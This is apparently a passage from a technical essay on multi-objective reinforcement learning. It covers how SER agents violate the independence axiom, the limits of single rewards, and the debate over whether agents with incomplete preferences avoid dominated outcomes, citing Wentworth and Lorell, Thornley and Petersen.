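An SER agent with a non-linear utility is not an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose its utility is the smaller of its two objective values, and it can choose (8, 0) for certain, (0, 8) for certain, or a fair coin toss between them. The toss has an average return of (4, 4), so its SER is 4, while each certain option has an SER of 0. The agent therefore prefers the toss to either certain option. An expected-utility maximiser cannot have this preference, because if it values (8, 0) at $x$ and (0, 8) at $y$, it values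 the toss at $(x+y)/2$, which is never more than the larger of $x$ and $y$.

An expected-utility maximiser that valued both prizes equally might still toss the coin, because the choice wouldn't matter to it. To tell the two agents apart, we can lower the prizes in the toss to (7, 0) and (0, 7), and assume the agent can't toss a coin of its own. The SER agent still chooses the toss, which now scores 3.5. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility rises with each objective would refuse, because each prize in the toss is worse than the matching certain prize.

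The best-known theorem about such agents, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives four conditions that preferences between lotteries must meet to be represented by an expected utility. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. Continuity means that, with the same preferences, it is indifferent between Y and some lottery over X and Z. Independence means that if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery with a half chance of X to the same lottery with Y in place of X.

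The SER agent breaks the last condition. It prefers a certain (1, 1), which scores 1, to a certain (8, 0), which scores 0. Its preference reverses if we combine each with a half chance of (0, 8), because the first average is then (0.5, 4.5), which scores 0.5, and the second is (4, 4), which scores 4.

The agent can lose a lot this way if it reconsiders its plan. Suppose the coin lands on (8, 0), and before the agent collects its prize, it can toss again for (7, 0) or (0, 7). Considering only future rewards, it scores the prize at 0 and the new toss at 3.5, so it tosses. If each further toss reduces the prize by another unit, it continues until it has (1, 0) or (0, 1). Its average prize falls from (4, 4) to (0.5, 0.5).

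An agent that evaluates its whole policy from the start doesn't toss again, because its average over all episodes is already balanced. By committing to that policy, the SER agent avoids dominated averages without being an expected-utility maximiser, so it is a counterexample to the simple form of the coherence claim.

In any single task, though, the agent's choice still maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, if it can randomise. With the prizes (8, 0) and (0, 8), a fair toss is among the best options for equal weights. If the prizes are (8, 0) and (0, 2), the SER agent picks the first with probability 0.2 and averages (1.6, 1.6). This choice is optimal only if the weight on objective one is 0.2, so the weights that describe the agent depend on what the task offers.

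### What a single reward can and can't express

Skalse and Abate prove a related result about rankings of policies that depend on each objective's average return, as SER rankings do. A single reward per state and action can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. No single reward can therefore reproduce a ranking by the smallest average, unless the same objective always has the smallest average or ties for it. They compare their result with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining several people's preferences into one.

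They explain this by saying that the best action may depend on the rewards received so far. That explanation fits ESR better than it fits the averages in their definition, since a policy without memory can match any policy's average return. The coin toss is a better explanation for averages, because an ordinary reward can't make the toss better than both of its prizes.

One ranking that no single reward can express comes from Space Traders, where the user wants the shortest time that keeps the success rate at or above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 88 percent and two policies meet it exactly, one faster than the other. If either policy's success rate drops slightly, it ranks below every acceptable policy. The average of an ordinary reward changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities, so that reward would have to give both policies the lowest score of any acceptable policy, and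 therefore the same score, even though the user prefers the faster one.

Finding a reward that makes one chosen policy optimal is much easier. Skalse and Abate note that such a reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state. For example, a designer could reward the trader for flying direct from A and taking the indirect route home, and penalise every other choice. The trader would then learn DI, the best deterministic policy, but the designer would have to know beforehand that DI was best. Skalse and Abate study complete rankings because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

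Some utilities have no best policy. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto, an agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SER utility of an expected return $(x, y)$ is $x/2 + y$, plus a bonus of 1 if $x$ is above zero. If the agent picks (1, 0) with probability $p > 0$, its utility is $2 - p/2$, so a smaller positive $p$ is always better. At $p = 0$, however, it loses the bonus and its utility drops to 1. Under SER, a continuous utility always has a best policy.

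### One target at a time

We can describe a return-conditioned agent as maximising the probability of reaching its target. The corresponding utility is 1 for the target return and 0 for every other return. In a deterministic task, an agent that exactly follows a table of recorded episodes fits this description. In a stochastic task, it may not. In the two-goal example by Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, the trained agent falls short of the best possible success rate.

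The utility also changes with the target. An agent that aims for (11, 0) in one episode and (0, 11) in the next maximises two different utilities, and the choice between those targets is left to whoever sets them. If the user always picks targets with the same utility function, the user and the agent together act like one expected-utility maximiser, but not if the user's choices vary from day to day for no particular reason.

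An agent can maximise a utility and still get a dominated result. For example, an agent that takes b and then c to reach the target (1, 1) maximises a utility that gives 1 to (1, 1) and 0 to every other total. Maximising a utility rules this out only if the utility rises with every objective.

An agent that promises an average, which Dima and colleagues propose for safety reasons, is more like the SER agent because its goal concerns the average. It may have to randomise between outcomes that the user wouldn't accept if they were certain.

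### The dispute over incomplete preferences

An agent that only rules out dominated options has incomplete preferences. In the two-step task, it has no preference between (11, 0) and (0, 11). This isn't indifference, because the agent would still have no preference if we improved the first total to (12, 0). A utility function can't represent these preferences, because it would have to give (0, 11) the same value as both (11, 0) and (12, 0), although the agent prefers (12, 0) to (11, 0).

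Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with such preferences will tend to complete them, although Wentworth had earlier argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated results. In their example, John and David must share a pizza. Writing David's utility first and John's second, mushroom is (1, 2), anchovy is (3, 1) and pepperoni is (2, 3). They receive a few random offers to swap their pizza, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects. They may therefore end up with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

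They can both gain by agreeing beforehand to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and their last offer is anchovy, and on 40 evenings they have anchovy and their last offer is pepperoni.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 40 | 0 | 140 | 80 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 40 | 140 | 140 |
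| John gives his up, David does so with probability one half | 0 | 40 | 20 | 160 | 100 |

In the last row, the average number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, so both people gain. The random draw happens once, when they make the agreement. Whatever the result, no vetoes remain between two of these toppings in the situations where the agreement applies, and the two people act on a more complete ranking than before.

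Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case where an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. In the two-step task, for example, the agent prefers (10, 10) to (1, 1) and can't compare (0, 11) with either. They conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable, because an agent with any other preferences would benefit from committing to more complete ones.

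Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. One is that the two people in it ignore future offers when they decide on a swap, but think ahead when they make the agreement. Another is that the two may not find an agreement that suits both if they disagree about which offers are likely. Wentworth and Lorell answer the first point by saying that a designer or a training process could set a shortsighted agent's preferences in advance. Designers do this when they give an ESR agent a fixed utility before training.

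The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and isn't about dominated results. The complete class theorem, which people also cite in this context, does concern dominated strategies, but it too assumes complete preferences. Thornley has a practical interest in the question because his proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown relies on incomplete preferences.

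Rodriguez-Soto also assumes that preferences over returns are complete. The paper shows that if they are transitive too, and every state has a best policy, then some utility function has exactly the same best policies. For SER, the proof assigns positive utility to the best average returns and 0 to all others, so constructing the function requires already knowing the best policies.

The result is false for ESR. The proof assigns an average utility to each distribution of returns separately, but the average utility of a coin toss is determined by the utilities of its two prizes. An agent can have complete and transitive preferences and still prefer a coin toss between (8, 0) and (0, 8) to getting either prize for certain. The toss is then its best policy, but any utility function that makes the toss optimal also makes both certain prizes optimal.

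### Remembering what the agent gave up

Thornley's alternative to completing preferences is a rule that an agent which has turned down an option doesn't later settle for anything worse. In the two-step task, an agent that takes b turns down (11, 0) and (10, 10). At step two, c would bring its total to (1, 1), which is worse than (10, 10), so the rule excludes c and the agent takes d, ending at (0, 11). If it takes a at step one, it can then choose either c or d. The rule therefore blocks only (1, 1) and leaves all three totals on the Pareto front available.

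To do this, the agent must remember the (10, 10) that it gave up by taking b, which neither the accrued reward nor the remaining target includes. It also needs the accrued reward to compare whole totals, since c alone gives (1, 0) and the agent must add the (0, 1) it received from b. In larger tasks, it would have to store every undominated total that it has passed up, which could be a long list.

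The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose it blocks a total X because the agent turned down a total Y that it prefers to X. If the agent prefers X to some total Z, it also prefers Y to Z, so the rule blocks Z too.

However, the agent has to look ahead. If c were the only option after b, an agent that had already taken b would end at (1, 1) whatever rule it followed. Before taking b, the agent must check that at least one of the totals it can still reach is no worse than any it gives up. If it doesn't know which options will come up, it needs to assign probabilities to them.

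Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a similar rule works in general. At each decision, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from there and excludes any that were worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. If its preferences contain no cycles and it reasons backwards from the end of the task, it never follows a plan that is worse than another available one, even when chance affects the results. The proofs don't require complete preferences.

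Thornley's rule also prevents the mistake in Space Traders when applied to average returns. If the trader takes the indirect route to B, it gives up DI. Flying direct from B would then give ID, which the rule excludes because it has the same success rate as DI but is slower. Teleporting home would give IT, which is worse than TI, another policy the trader has given up, so only II remains. A trader that looks ahead from A sees that only II and DI meet the threshold and stay within the rule, and it chooses DI, the faster of the two. But it needs the average returns of all nine policies to do this, so in larger tasks it has the same problem as whole-policy options.

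Another worry is that an agent following such a rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, since each choice limits the later ones. Petersen calls this trammelling and replies that we should distinguish what an agent may choose from what it does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water picks one arbitrarily. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay. For agents that meet options they had never considered, Petersen proves a limit on how far their preferences can become complete, however many choices they face.

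The reply doesn't remove the worry within a single episode. After b, the agent must take d, just like an agent that values objective two more than ten times as highly as objective one. An observer who sees only this episode can't tell the two agents apart.

The difference shows over many episodes. An agent with incomplete preferences may end at (11, 0), (10, 10) or (0, 11) in different episodes. An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if it valued all three equally. If we then raise the reward for a from (10, 0) to (11, 0), the totals after a become (12, 0) and (11, 10). The expected-utility maximiser now stops choosing (0, 11) if its utility rises with each objective, because both other totals have improved. The agent with incomplete preferences may keep choosing (0, 11), because neither (12, 0) nor (11, 10) dominates it.
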